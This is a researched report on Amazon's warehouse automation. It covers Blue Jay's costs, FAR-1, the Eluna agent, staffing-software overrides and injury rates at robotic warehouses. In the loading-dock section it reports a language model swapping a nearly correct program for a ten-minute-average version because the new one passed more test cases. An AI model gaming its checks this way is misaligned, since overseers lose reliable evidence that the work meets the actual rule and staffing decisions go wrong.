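cost per station = (design cost ÷ number of stations) + building cost + installation cost

Simulation mainly reduces the design cost and does little to lower the price of parts and materials such as motors and steel. Suppose Amazon wanted 100 stations, each costing $3 million to build and install, and simulation cut the design cost from $30 million to $10 million. The cost per station, including design, would fall by only 6%, from $3.3 million to $3.1 million. Faster design has other benefits, such as putting the machine to work sooner.

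Simulation can help somewhat with installation. Engineers can model a whole building as well as a robot, and NVIDIA reported that the carmaker Lucid Motors uses digital twins to plan its factories. Amazon could have used one to check whether an overhead track would fit in a particular warehouse, but it would still have had to pay for any reinforcement the ceiling needed.

By January 2026, Amazon had already spent the money to design Blue Jay. The case for continuing then depended on whether each additional station would earn back the cost of building and installing it, and on how many suitable buildings there would be. Amazon could end up with too few places to use a robot made for the Local Vending Machine, even if the robot worked as intended.

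Still, a robot's cost per item depends partly on the quality of its AI, because a station that handles more items spreads its cost over more of them. A hypothetical station that costs $540,000 a year and runs for 6,000 hours would cost 30 cents per item at 300 items per hour. If frequent failed picks reduced the rate to 200, each item would cost 45 cents. People inside the company might then describe the robot as too expensive, although better software would have made it affordable. Outsiders cannot tell how much of Blue Jay's reported cost problem came from its software without knowing the robot's speed and error rate.

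The plan for Flex Cell is modest evidence that the software was worth keeping. If Blue Jay's arms had been unable to handle ordinary goods, Amazon would have had little reason to build a successor from its parts. But the plan was described by unnamed sources, and Amazon has an obvious interest in stressing how much of a canceled project survives. The best-supported explanation for the withdrawal is that Blue Jay was too costly and awkward for the warehouses Amazon now wanted. Nobody outside the company has shown whether Blue Jay's AI worked well.

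### Amazon's robots after Blue Jay

Amazon continued working on robot AI afterward. In June 2026, it presented a new version of Proteus, a mobile robot that moves carts of packages. Davey reported that the current version works only in dock areas, moving carts that weigh up to nearly 400 kilograms. The new one is meant to travel across the whole warehouse floor, bring in arriving containers and carry goods between workstations.

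Employees will be able to instruct the new Proteus in ordinary language, and the robot will work out the priority, route and timing. This is harder than following a fixed route because the software has to turn a loosely worded request into safe movements among people. FreightWaves reported that Amazon was still testing the robot in its labs and expected to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Amazon was clearer about this project's stage than it had been about Blue Jay's.

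At the same event, Amazon announced wider use of Vulcan and of STARK, a robotic system that lifts full totes off conveyors and puts them on carts. STARK began with a pilot in Barcelona, and Amazon plans to have it at 15 European sites by 2027. Its task is much narrower than Blue Jay's because a tote is a rigid box of known size, whatever it holds. Amazon is also exploring fully automated delivery stations, according to *Amazon eyes 'fully automated' delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026).

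The most ambitious of the new systems is FAR-1, an AI model for robots that Amazon introduced in 2026. Infobae reported that it has 62 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. One billion of them turn camera images into a form the model can use, and another billion produce its outputs. The remaining 60 billion are in a central model made of specialized components. Only some of these components are active at each step, which saves computing time.

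FAR-1 can take in and produce text, images, outlines of objects and maps of their distance from the camera. A picking robot needs these abilities before it can choose a grip. In Amazon's tests, the model matched or outperformed specialized models at separating the objects in an image and at estimating depth from several cameras. It answers a question about a new image in less than 200 milliseconds. Large general-purpose models can take minutes to solve geometric problems, which is too slow for a robot that handles an item every few seconds.

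The model can also generate the next frames of a scene, so it can act as a simulator. An ordinary digital twin calculates what will happen from rules about force and friction that engineers have written, while a model like FAR-1 learns from data what usually happens next. It might therefore learn how a crumpled bag behaves, which nobody has managed to describe in equations, but it can also generate frames that look convincing and are physically wrong. Engineers would still need to check its predictions against real hardware.

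FAR-1 already runs on about 500 robots in Amazon's operations, and the company keeps adding difficult cases, such as very cluttered spaces, to its training data. That fleet could ease the shortage of physical data that Business Insider described. If each robot worked 20 hours a day and Amazon recorded all of it, the fleet would produce half a million hours of data in 50 days, as much as Generalist AI used for GEN-1. Many of those hours would be repetitive, though, which would make them less useful.

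Amazon has not said what tasks the 500 robots perform or where they work, so it is unclear whether any pick and stow loose items as Blue Jay did. The company plans to expand the deployment tenfold in 2027, which would bring FAR-1 to about 5,000 robots, equal to about 0.5% of its current fleet.

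## How does Project Eluna advise warehouse managers?

Project Eluna is software, so it doesn't need the motors, steel and overhead track that reportedly made Blue Jay expensive. SiliconANGLE wrote at the launch that Eluna would aid Blue Jay, but Amazon described no connection between the two. Withdrawing the robot gave the company no obvious reason to withdraw the software.

Amazon described Eluna as a tool that advises managers but leaves decisions to them. A manager could ask, "Where should we shift people to avoid a bottleneck?" and get a recommendation based on live and past data from the building.

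Sortation was a sensible place to start the Tennessee pilot because sorters scan every package, which produces good counts of what is going where. Amazon does not appear to have published results from the pilot.

Amazon did not explain how Eluna would later help with employee rotations and maintenance. For rotations, the software would presumably need to track how long each person has spent on tasks that strain the same muscles. For maintenance, it could look for a time when stopping a machine would delay the fewest packages. Either goal can conflict with clearing a bottleneck. For example, the person nearest a busy lane may already have been lifting boxes all morning.

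In July 2026, Liu, Sreekar and colleagues at Amazon's warehouse technology and robotics division gave more detail in *Eluna*, which describes a system of that name already working in Amazon's warehouses. They did not mention the October announcement or Tennessee, so only the shared name and division suggest that it is the same project. It probably is, but the version in the pilot may have worked differently.

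### From a question to a recommendation

An advisory system of this kind usually combines a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, with other programs. The model first identifies what the manager is asking about, such as which area and how far ahead. It then calls one program to look up current counts in the building's databases and another to forecast how many packages will arrive in the next hour or two. The system may also use an optimizer, which compares possible arrangements of workers and picks the best one within set limits. Finally, the language model writes a few sentences explaining the result.

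A well-built system therefore takes its numbers from the databases, the forecast and the optimizer, and uses the language model to put them into words. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, a 2026 paper on AI agents for industrial equipment, argues for this division. Software that queries a database counts and combines records the same way every time, but a language model may not.

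The division is less clear in practice. In such systems, the language model commonly writes a short program that fetches the data and calculates the figures, according to *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026). The computer does the arithmetic correctly, but the model chooses which data to use and over what period, and if it chooses badly, the result measures the wrong quantity.

### An example with two lanes

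Suppose lane A of a sorting area receives 4,600 packages an hour. Ten people work there, and each sorts 400 an hour. The backlog grows by

packages arriving per hour − (workers × packages each worker sorts per hour)

which is 4,600 − (10 × 400) = 600 packages an hour, or 900 in 90 minutes. Lane B also has ten workers but receives only 3,200 packages an hour, so it could handle 800 more. An optimizer would compare the options for moving people from B to A:

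| Workers moved | Lane A, per hour | Lane B, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 pile up | Room for 800 more |
| One | 200 pile up | Room for 400 more |
| Two | Room for 200 more | No room to spare |
| Three | Room for 600 more | 400 pile up |

Moving two workers is the only option that stops packages from piling up in either lane. The language model could then generate a message advising the manager to move two people from lane B to lane A because A will otherwise be 900 packages behind in an hour and a half.

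Forecasting a bottleneck lets the manager move the two workers before a backlog forms. If the manager waits until 900 packages have piled up, the larger team in lane A shrinks the backlog by only 200 packages an hour and needs four and a half hours to clear it.

The recommendation should also include a warning that the area is nearly at capacity and may soon need another worker. Together, the 20 workers can sort 8,000 packages an hour, and 7,800 are arriving, so moving people around cannot create more than 200 packages an hour of spare capacity. After the move, all of it is in lane A. If the second worker spent only half of each hour there, lane A would just keep up and the spare capacity would be in lane B.

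### How Amazon's published system works

Eluna, as Liu and colleagues described it, starts from standard operating procedures, the written instructions employees follow when something goes wrong. It stores each procedure as a map of connected steps. A step can check for a symptom or cause, calculate a figure, test whether an action is allowed, or carry out the action, and its result determines which steps come next.

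When a measurement crosses a threshold, a main agent retrieves only the part of the map reachable from that measurement. It assigns the individual checks to sub-agents, which can run in parallel. Each sub-agent receives the detailed instructions for its own check, writes code to query the live data and returns a short conclusion. The main agent therefore never has to read all the raw data, and it alone makes the decisions about actions. It can also look up definitions and records of past incidents in a knowledge base.

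None of the five tools the researchers listed is a dedicated forecaster or optimizer, though the agent could run either in code. The system finds the cause of a problem that has already triggered an alert. This could still prevent a bigger jam further along, but it is not quite the foresight Amazon advertised.

The team first tested the system on 1,500 real situations from robotic conveyance, the machinery that moves goods through the building. The largest model was too slow for this work, so the team had it solve past cases while keeping notes on its mistakes, then trained smaller models on its correct solutions. The smaller models did about as well as the large one in less than half the time.

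The smallest trained model got every action in a situation right 165% more often than an untrained model that was fast enough for the job. The paper gives only relative gains, but because no score can exceed 100%, the untrained model can't have got every action right in more than about 38% of situations. The large model got every action right about 15% more often with Eluna's step-by-step map and sub-agents than when a single agent received the whole procedure at once.

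Eluna's other published use is an office task, handling tickets in which employees ask to consolidate stock for inspection. The harder tickets take a person about six minutes each. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the stock, checks the constraints and submits the pick, typically in a little over three minutes. A wrong decision sends someone to fetch an item that nobody can process and holds up the queue.

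Experienced employees judged 94% of the agent's decisions correct in a sample of 410 tickets, which leaves about 25 errors. All the tickets came from one building on one day. The reviewers saw the agent's reasoning before they judged its decisions, which may have made them more inclined to agree. The team split the tickets among reviewers instead of having several people judge each one, so it could not measure how often reviewers would have disagreed.

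By mid-2026, Eluna was taking actions as well as giving advice. It submitted picks and had handled about 8,000 conveyance alerts autonomously. If one of these actions is wrong, a manager has to notice and reverse it, whereas they could ignore bad advice.

### The loading dock

A related system handles a task closer to the one in Tennessee. In *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026) built on Eluna's design to handle alarms at an outbound dock, where packages are sorted and loaded onto trucks. The procedure has 44 checks and 19 possible actions, which range from cheap ones, such as sending an alert or redirecting the flow of packages, to costly ones, such as shutting down equipment or changing staffing.

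In the original design, sub-agents wrote new code for each check whenever an alarm went off. The team instead had a language model write one program per check in advance, test it on past cases and correct it. On 1,500 past alarms, the change cut the error rate from 1.7% to 0.8% with one model and from 2.8% to 1.8% with another. In live use, it cut the typical response time by 42%. The programs have since run on more than 5,000 live alarms.

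These error rates are low, but they measure only how well the agent follows the procedure. The researchers took the correct answers from a conventional program they wrote with guidance from warehouse experts. If the procedure calls for the wrong staffing change, an agent could score 100% and still leave the dock jammed.

A conventional program can produce the correct answers, but the researchers argue for a language model mostly because it would make maintenance easier. That program worked on complete historical records, while live data has gaps and comes in other formats. Engineers could write programs for live data by hand, but they would have to fix them whenever a data source changed. The language model can do much of that work, though people still review each new version before it goes into use. This advantage is plausible, but the paper does not compare the cost of the two approaches.

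### How the advice can go wrong

In the two-lane example, moving two workers is the right decision only if every number is accurate. Suppose the count for lane B is 20 minutes old and the lane now receives 3,600 packages an hour. After the move, its eight remaining workers can sort only 3,200 an hour, so the bottleneck shifts to lane B, where 400 packages pile up every hour.

A forecast can also be wrong even when the current data is accurate. If the rush in lane A lasted only half an hour and arrivals then fell to 3,400 an hour, the original ten workers would fall 300 packages behind and catch up within another half hour. Moving two people there would help little, and they would lose time walking there and back.

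Some errors are harder to spot because the number is current but doesn't mean what it's expected to mean. Kujanpää and colleagues found such errors at the dock. One check was supposed to count ongoing events, but the live data source supplied a running total. Another source switched from percentages to decimals without notice, so 75 became 0.75.

An error like that could easily lead to bad staffing advice. One of the dock checks allows workers to be moved elsewhere only if a conveyor belt is empty enough. If the belt is 75% full but the software reads 0.75%, the workers there seem to have nothing to do. The language model could then explain that the belt is almost empty and two people can move. This explanation would sound as convincing as a correct one, because the model bases both on the number it receives.

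Amazon's researchers found the running total and the switch to decimals by using a separate monitoring agent that looks for odd patterns in the logs of many alarms. A manager who sees one recommendation at a time would be much less likely to notice either problem. It would help if Eluna showed the measurement, its unit and the time it was taken alongside the advice, so that a manager could compare them with the belt.

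The written procedure can also cause mistakes. The rule for that same belt uses a five-minute average, but its wording was ambiguous. In one run, the language model wrote a nearly correct program, then replaced it with one that used a ten-minute average because the new version failed fewer of the test cases. Suppose workers are removed when the average falls below 40%, and the belt is 10% full for five minutes and 50% full for the next five. The five-minute average is 50%, which would keep the workers there, but the ten-minute average is 30%, so they would be removed just as the belt is filling up.

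In a separate experiment, the researchers made the instructions clearer by adding examples of rare cases and rewording the ambiguous rule. With the clearer instructions, the share of checks for which the model's program made no errors on the test cases rose from 94.5% to 99.9%.

Finally, the data may leave out something important. Lane A might have only 11 workstations, so a twelfth worker would have no place to work. Or the two workers from lane B might be new to lane A and sort only 250 packages an hour each. The lane would then handle 4,500 packages an hour and still fall behind by 100 an hour. A manager on the floor may know this and override the recommendation, but the optimizer cannot account for it until someone records it.

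### Advice from an outdated wiki

Bad advice from an AI tool has already played a part in a failure at Amazon, though on its shopping site rather than in a warehouse. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the site had suffered four serious incidents in one week, the worst of which left shoppers unable to check out or see prices for six hours. Amazon said that one of the recent incidents involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It did not say whether this was the six-hour failure.

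The AI's share of the blame is disputed. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss it. Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of the incidents. It called even the cause of the wiki incident "unrelated to AI", saying its systems had let one engineer's mistake spread too far.

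That last claim is hard to accept as worded, because the engineer was acting on the tool's advice. Weak safeguards may explain why the damage was so large, but both the advice and the safeguards needed fixing. Amazon said it had addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

Eluna could fail in a similar way, since it also looks up information in internal documents. If a page still lists 12 workstations in lane A after a renovation removed one, the system could recommend an impossible move even though every live count is correct. Liu and colleagues traced the remaining errors in their tests to poor data and gaps in the written procedures, not to the agent's reasoning. Better language models would prevent few such errors unless they also learned to notice when a document is out of date.

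Leaving a person in charge is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. The engineer could reject the advice but probably had no reason to doubt it. A warehouse manager with a few minutes to prevent a jam has even less time to check the advice.

### What a fair test would measure

Before Amazon's dock team puts a new version of its agent into use, it runs that version on live alarms without letting it affect anything, and people review the cases where it disagrees with the current version. Amazon could test Eluna's forecasts in the same way, by recording each predicted backlog and comparing it with what happened. The predictions would have to be hidden from managers during the test, because if a manager acted on a correct warning and prevented the jam, the forecast would look wrong.

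Such a trial can't show whether the advice helps, because nobody follows it. To find out, Amazon would have to let managers use Eluna only on randomly chosen shifts. Comparing this year's holiday season with last year's would not be enough, since the number of packages, the temporary staff and the machines would also have changed.

The most useful measure would be the number of packages that miss their truck. Amazon should count them across the whole building, so that moving a jam from one lane to another doesn't count as a success. It should also record false alarms, how often workers have to change places, and how much time managers spend on dashboards, since Amazon originally promised that Eluna would reduce that time.

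A fair test would also compare Eluna with a basic staffing calculator, because the arithmetic for the two lanes fits in a spreadsheet. If managers with Eluna do better than managers who have only their old dashboards, the gain may come from that arithmetic rather than the language model. Giving a third group of shifts the calculator would show how much the language model adds.

The test would also need to be large. Suppose serious jams occur on 20% of shifts and Eluna reduces this to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, Amazon would need about 900 shifts with Eluna and 900 without. One building with two shifts a day would take about two and a half years, so a single holiday season in Tennessee would have been too short for this test. Ten buildings could finish in about three months, or sooner if Amazon counted late packages instead of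 jammed shifts, because a count gives more information about each shift than a yes or no.

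## What happens when software tells managers where to move workers?

Amazon has not published how often managers followed Eluna's advice. The closest evidence is about other Amazon staffing tools, which Business Insider described in June and July 2026 from internal documents and Slack messages. No public source links these tools to Eluna, but they address the same question Amazon used to demonstrate Eluna, which is where to move workers to avoid a bottleneck. The tools have already caused an argument inside Amazon over who should make that decision.

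### Three staffing tools

The July report named three tools, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary. DOPLERS calculates a staffing plan. Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving people from one area to another as the work changes. Right Link Station automatically records when employees in support roles check in. It recommends nothing, but a plan is presumably more reliable if the software has a record of who is working where.

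Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish article on the June report, explains that Full Facility Load Balancing compares package volumes, forecasts and other data about every three minutes. Amazon saw particular room for savings where employees load packages into carts and containers, a job that takes up much of the working time in robotic warehouses. It had found in internal reviews that many buildings missed their productivity targets while people stood at stations that had temporarily run out of work.

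Software that recalculates every three minutes should not move workers that often. Suppose a worker needs five minutes to walk to another lane and start work there, and another five to come back. At the 400 packages an hour in the earlier two-lane example, waiting out a three-minute lull wastes enough time to sort 20 packages, while going to the other lane and back wastes enough to sort 67. Moving is worthwhile only if the lull lasts longer than ten minutes, so the software has to predict how long a lull will last as well as detect it.

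### The estimated savings

Amazon estimated in internal documents that wide use of load balancing could save nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. The company now calls these figures inaccurate and says they came from hypothetical models, not real productivity, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026).

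The estimate at least seems to use a realistic cost for an hour of work. Dividing $193 million by 7 million hours gives about $28 an hour. Madan (2026), in *Amazon raises minimum starting pay for full-time core operations employees to $20/hour*, put average pay in the company's US operations at nearly $24. In Illinois, Amazon reports an average base wage of more than $23 and total compensation of more than $30 including benefits.

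At 2,000 hours per full-time year, 7 million hours equal the work of about 3,500 people. The documents described a rollout to dozens of fulfillment and sorting centers in North America. If that meant 50 buildings, each would save an average of 140,000 hours a year, the work of 70 full-time employees. That would be 2% of the staff in a building as large as the one in Kent.

A saving of that size is plausible if people often wait for work. But Amazon has not said whether the model subtracts walking time or assumes that managers make every recommended move. If managers made only half of the moves, and those were worth as much on average as the others, the saving would fall to about $97 million, so Amazon had a financial reason to worry about managers overriding the recommendations.

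### Why managers overrode the software

Managers ignored recommendations, asked engineers to switch off the automation and bypassed it in other ways, IT之家 reported. Some complained that the software cut staff after brief drops in package volume. Others said it moved people out of urgent areas or prevented managers from reassigning idle workers. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, a Spanish account of the same report, adds that some employees had no tasks while Amazon's systems synchronized. One manager blamed the automatic staffing changes for packages that circled the building several times before anyone processed them.

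The two lanes show how a brief lull can cause trouble. With 4,600 packages an hour arriving in lane A and 3,200 in lane B, moving two of B's ten workers to A looked right. But suppose that 3,200 is a short dip and lane B normally receives 3,800. Once arrivals recover, the options look like this:

| Workers moved | Lane A, per hour | Lane B, per hour | Total backlog growth, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
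| None | 600 pile up | Room for 200 more | 600 |
| One | 200 pile up | 200 pile up | 400 |
| Two | Room for 200 more | 600 pile up | 600 |

Lane B falls behind by 600 packages an hour if the manager follows the advice, and lane A falls behind by the same amount if the manager rejects it. Moving one person is better than either, though 400 packages an hour still pile up because 8,400 arrive and the 20 workers can sort only 8,000. The manager may have known something important about lane B, but made no use of it by simply refusing.

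Managers also know their workers. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes one who asked whether the software accounted for the fact that Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds, is "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under five feet tall and weighs less than 100 pounds. A plan that treats everyone as equally fast will leave some lanes short. But the manager compared the two by age and size, and didn't mention how much work either gets done. Software could use each person's measured speed instead, but that would mean monitoring people even more closely.

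Some managers overrode the software for a reason less helpful to the building as a whole: they wanted to keep extra people in their own areas to protect productivity there. A manager who keeps ten people in lane B through a long quiet spell protects lane B's results while lane A's packages miss their trucks. Amazon's documents also describe overstaffing and edited time records that hid working hours, and BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* mentions "loopholes" that managers used to add staff hours.

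### The plan for "hard enforcement"

Amazon concluded that recommendations alone would not change what managers did. In a planning document quoted by Shopifreaks, it called enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism" and wrote that "hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." Its roadmap included limits on how far managers could depart from the software's advice. One of its measures of success for the year was fewer manual changes to staffing.

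Soon after an early test of enforcement began, a warehouse manager asked engineers to turn it off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended it within minutes.

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the July report was wrong. It said that it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document. It also said the Slack channel included only a handful of managers and was meant to collect constructive feedback, so the complaints did not reflect the current state of the technology.

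A feedback channel will contain more complaints than praise, so it can't show how common the problems were. But Amazon's reply mostly concerned the pilot, while the documents described plans for after it. Dagens PS reported a plan to bring load balancing to every robotic fulfillment center in North America during 2026. Amazon said that plans for a wider rollout could still change but, in its reported reply, did not say whether hard enforcement was still the goal.

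### Judging advice that managers ignore

One internal document argued that Amazon could not meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. This is partly right. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad, and managers reject 20 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones. They follow the other 65, of which 60 are good. Measuring only the moves that took place would put the software's accuracy at 92%, when it is actually 80%.

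In this example, the managers prevented 15 bad moves and blocked 20 good ones. Their overrides were worthwhile if the harm from a bad move is at least a third greater than the benefit of a good one, which is quite possible if bad moves make packages miss their trucks. Amazon's planned measure of success would not show whether the overrides were worthwhile, because it counts sensible and foolish overrides the same way.

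As with Eluna, Amazon can check the software's forecasts by counting the packages that arrive, without enforcing anything. Packages that workers missed may come round again and be counted twice, but scans can identify them. It is harder to find out what would have happened if managers had made a move they didn't make.

In spring 2019, Amazon came close to enforcing a program's staffing decisions. It told managers in Kent to rely on AutoFlow, which recalculated staffing every 15 minutes. They could override it if they saw something go wrong, but were mostly to leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department there, told BloombergQuint that the message was to "let the train run into the wall" and learn from the result. Shobe believed the department's own staff would have done better than the software.

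At first AutoFlow overreacted to modest changes in demand, sending people to new stations and then back a couple of hours later. BloombergQuint reported that it improved over time, which supports Amazon's argument that software has to run before engineers can fix it. But the article gave no measurements, and seven years later managers were making much the same complaint about a tool that recalculates five times as often.

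Companies can also learn what a staffing change does without enforcement. In *Setting Retail Staffing Levels*, researchers at a large specialty retailer used random daily differences between planned and actual staffing to estimate how staffing affects revenue. They then changed staffing in a few test stores and finally in 168 stores over six months. Revenue rose by 4.5%, and annual profit by nearly $7.4 million, in line with the estimates.

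Amazon could not use managers' overrides in the same way, because managers override for a reason. A manager who expects a rush keeps more people, and the rush then makes the extra people look useful or the lane look slow. To separate the effect of the override from the effect of the rush, Amazon would have to allow overrides on some randomly chosen shifts and restrict them on others. It would also need to let managers override in emergencies on the restricted shifts, and it should count those emergencies in the results.

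### Overrides in other businesses

Field experiments in retail support both sides of the dispute. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal Management Science, cites that experiment as evidence that rejecting an algorithm's advice can hurt performance.

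The overview also summarizes a later experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at a US car-parts chain, which had a better result. People adjusted the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm, and profits rose by 4.92% on average. Their judgment helped most with products that had high margins, little sales history or large suppliers.

The two experiments may have differed in many ways, but one possible explanation is that people stepped in at different points. In the later experiment, they corrected the forecast and let the algorithm calculate the order. A warehouse manager could do the same by changing lane B's expected arrivals from 3,200 to 3,800. The software would then recommend moving one worker instead of two. The manager could not get that recommendation by accepting or rejecting the original advice.

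*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study at another large retailer, found that managers improved forecasts when past data was scarce or uncertainty was high, but made them worse when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. Both effects could apply to the same Amazon manager, who may know that a late truck is about to arrive and also want to keep spare workers to help their area's figures.

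People also tend to use their own knowledge poorly. In three experiments on predicting demand, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people gave the algorithm's forecast a fairly constant weight, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. Suppose the software predicts 3,200 packages and the manager expects 3,800. A manager who always averages the two will plan for 3,500. That is too low if the manager has just seen a full truck arrive, and probably too high if the 3,800 is only a guess. The participants did better when the researchers told them which information the algorithm used, and Amazon could cheaply give its managers the same help.

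Rejecting advice can also help when the advice contradicts itself. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan applications that the overview describes, found that people and an algorithm together did better than either alone in all four versions of the task. The benefit grew when the evaluators used signs of inconsistency to reject flawed recommendations. In a warehouse, the software might advise a manager to move workers out of a lane that the same screen shows as nearly full.

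Managers' trust in the software may depend on how well it works early on. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. Managers reacted more strongly to a poor forecast when it came from AI than when it came from a traditional model. If warehouse managers react the same way, a poor first version could lead them to keep overriding the software even after it improves.

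Workers without a manager's authority also reject advice from software. Drivers on a ride-hailing platform were less likely to follow its suggestions about where to go when these conflicted with their own experience or with what other drivers were doing. These drivers face few consequences for refusing, but an Amazon employee who stays in lane B after being told to leave disobeys an instruction.

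All these decisions allow more time than those in a warehouse. *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024), probably the closest match in subject, examines how managers can raise labor productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. A store manager can think about next week's schedule overnight, but a warehouse manager whose software recalculates every three minutes may have little time to consider one recommendation before the next arrives, so overrides in warehouses could well be less accurate.

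### When advice becomes an instruction

A recommendation is clearly advice if managers can decline it and nobody tracks their refusals. If Amazon counts refusals against managers, following the software is safer for them even when they think it is wrong, though Amazon could still truthfully say that managers make the final decision. If the recommendations were strictly enforced, the software would decide where workers go within set limits, and managers could at most ask for an exception.

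Shopifreaks noted that Amazon still holds managers accountable for decisions it wants them to leave to software. In the two-lane example, lane B's manager might have to explain a growing backlog after a move they had tried to refuse. To judge managers fairly, Amazon would have to record which moves they chose and which the software imposed.

Managers could also gain more time to talk to their teams if software handles routine moves, as Amazon promised for Eluna. But the company could instead give each manager more people to supervise. According to US government figures quoted by BloombergQuint, a logistics warehouse manager supervised about 10 workers in 2012 and almost twice as many in 2020. A former Amazon engineering executive recalled that bosses had sometimes become little more than "faces behind laptops."

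Workers are told to move whether software or a manager makes the decision, but it matters to them whether someone nearby can change it. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) examined how fulfillment center workers experience management by algorithm. The workers felt that managers could strengthen or weaken an algorithm's effect on them, depending on whether a manager looked into the reasons for an unusual number. Strict enforcement of the software's decisions would leave managers less room to help in this way. But the workers also saw managers as their only source of unpredictability, so some might prefer a consistent rule to a boss who gives the worst jobs to the same people.

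A move can also hurt a worker's performance figures. Fairwork (2025) describes British warehouse employees who must meet "the rate", a pace set by an algorithm. The US Senate HELP Committee, which covers health and labor, reported that Amazon requires workers to complete each task within a certain time and limits the time they spend inactive. If someone who sorts 400 packages an hour changes lanes four times in a ten-hour shift and loses five minutes each time, their average falls to about 387 an hour. They would miss a target of 400 because they followed instructions. Amazon has not said how it treats the time lost in these moves.

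Finally, some of the time Amazon hopes to save is time workers spend waiting at a station with nothing to do. The company counts this as lost working time, but it is also a chance to rest for people who have been lifting packages since the start of their shift.

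## Do warehouse robots reduce injuries?

Amazon said Blue Jay would help keep employees in their "power zone", the range from mid-thigh to mid-chest where lifting a load held close to the body causes the least strain. But in its reply to a Senate report on its safety record, Amazon put the upper limit at the shoulder, which puts more shelves within the zone.

Holding a load close matters because of leverage. The turning force that an item puts on the lower back is

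turning force = weight × horizontal distance from the spine

A ten-kilogram box weighs about 100 newtons. Held 25 centimeters from the spine, it produces a turning force of 25 newton-meters. The back muscles have to pull with roughly 500 newtons to counter this, because they work only about five centimeters from the pivot. Holding the box at 50 centimeters doubles both the turning force and the pull required. Bending down to a low shelf adds the weight of the upper body to the load on the back, and reaching above the shoulder strains the shoulder joint.

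Amazon already has software that steers people toward the power zone when they pick and stow. The company reported that this reduced cumulative force by an average of 5% on the lower back and 7% on the shoulder. If the force adds up with every item, handling 6% more items would cancel the reduction for the lower back.

No one appears to have published injury data for Blue Jay, and the robot probably wasn't in use long enough to produce useful data. A typical rate at Amazon is six recordable injuries per 100 workers per year, meaning injuries serious enough that US rules require the employer to log them. At that rate, if 100 people worked around Blue Jay for three months, the expected number would be 1.5, so a count of zero or three could easily be chance. The useful evidence comes from Amazon's older robots.

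### Fewer severe injuries, more of the others

The main independent study, *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, *ILR Review*, April 2025), compared Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers with its conventional ones. It drew partly on records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026).

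In the study, an injury was severe if the employee missed work, as with a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems that didn't cause missed work but often led to lighter duties. The robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The increase was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, according to *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), an account of the study from George Mason University, Greenwood's own university.

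Both results make sense given what the robots do. Amazon's wheeled robots remove long walks and some heavy lifting, and with them many chances to fall or get badly hurt. The worker then stands in one place and repeats the remaining movements faster. Carrier Management (2020), citing an investigation by the news organization Reveal, gave expected rates of about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. A rough formula for strain injuries is

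strain injuries = items handled × risk per item

If a robot halves the risk per item but the worker handles four times as many items, strain injuries double.

The researchers found evidence that the faster pace explained at least part of the increase. They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Those in robotic buildings described the work as "not physically exhausting" but reported far higher targets, in some cases two or three times the usual pick rate. Some felt burned out by the repetition and others "zoned out". People who post about their jobs may not be typical, and nobody checked their accounts, so the posts are more useful for suggesting how the injuries happen than for estimating how common they are.

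Whether total injuries rise depends on the mix at the start. With invented round numbers:

| Injuries per year | Conventional warehouse | Robotic warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 60 |
| Non-severe | 100 | 177 |
| Total | 200 | 237 |

If the conventional warehouse had started with 300 severe injuries instead of 100, the total would have fallen from 400 to 357. The total would stay the same if the warehouse started with a little under two severe injuries for every non-severe one. Amazon's US sites were well below that ratio in 2020, with 2.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers that led to missed work and 3.9 that did not. These rates come from *Failure to Deliver* (2025), in which the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, analyzed data that Amazon gave the federal safety regulator, OSHA.

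In the table, the robots prevent 40 severe injuries and add 77 non-severe ones. Despite the higher total, workers are better off if a severe injury is at least twice as bad as a non-severe one. But "non-severe" injuries can last a long time. In 2024, Amazon recorded 36,694 injuries that led to missed work or lighter duties, and about 1.69 million days of lighter duties or job transfers, an average of 46 days per injury on top of any days spent at home.

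### What the study cannot tell

The study compared robotic buildings with conventional ones, which may also differ in other ways, such as age, size or the goods they hold. It therefore does not prove that any particular robot caused or prevented an injury.

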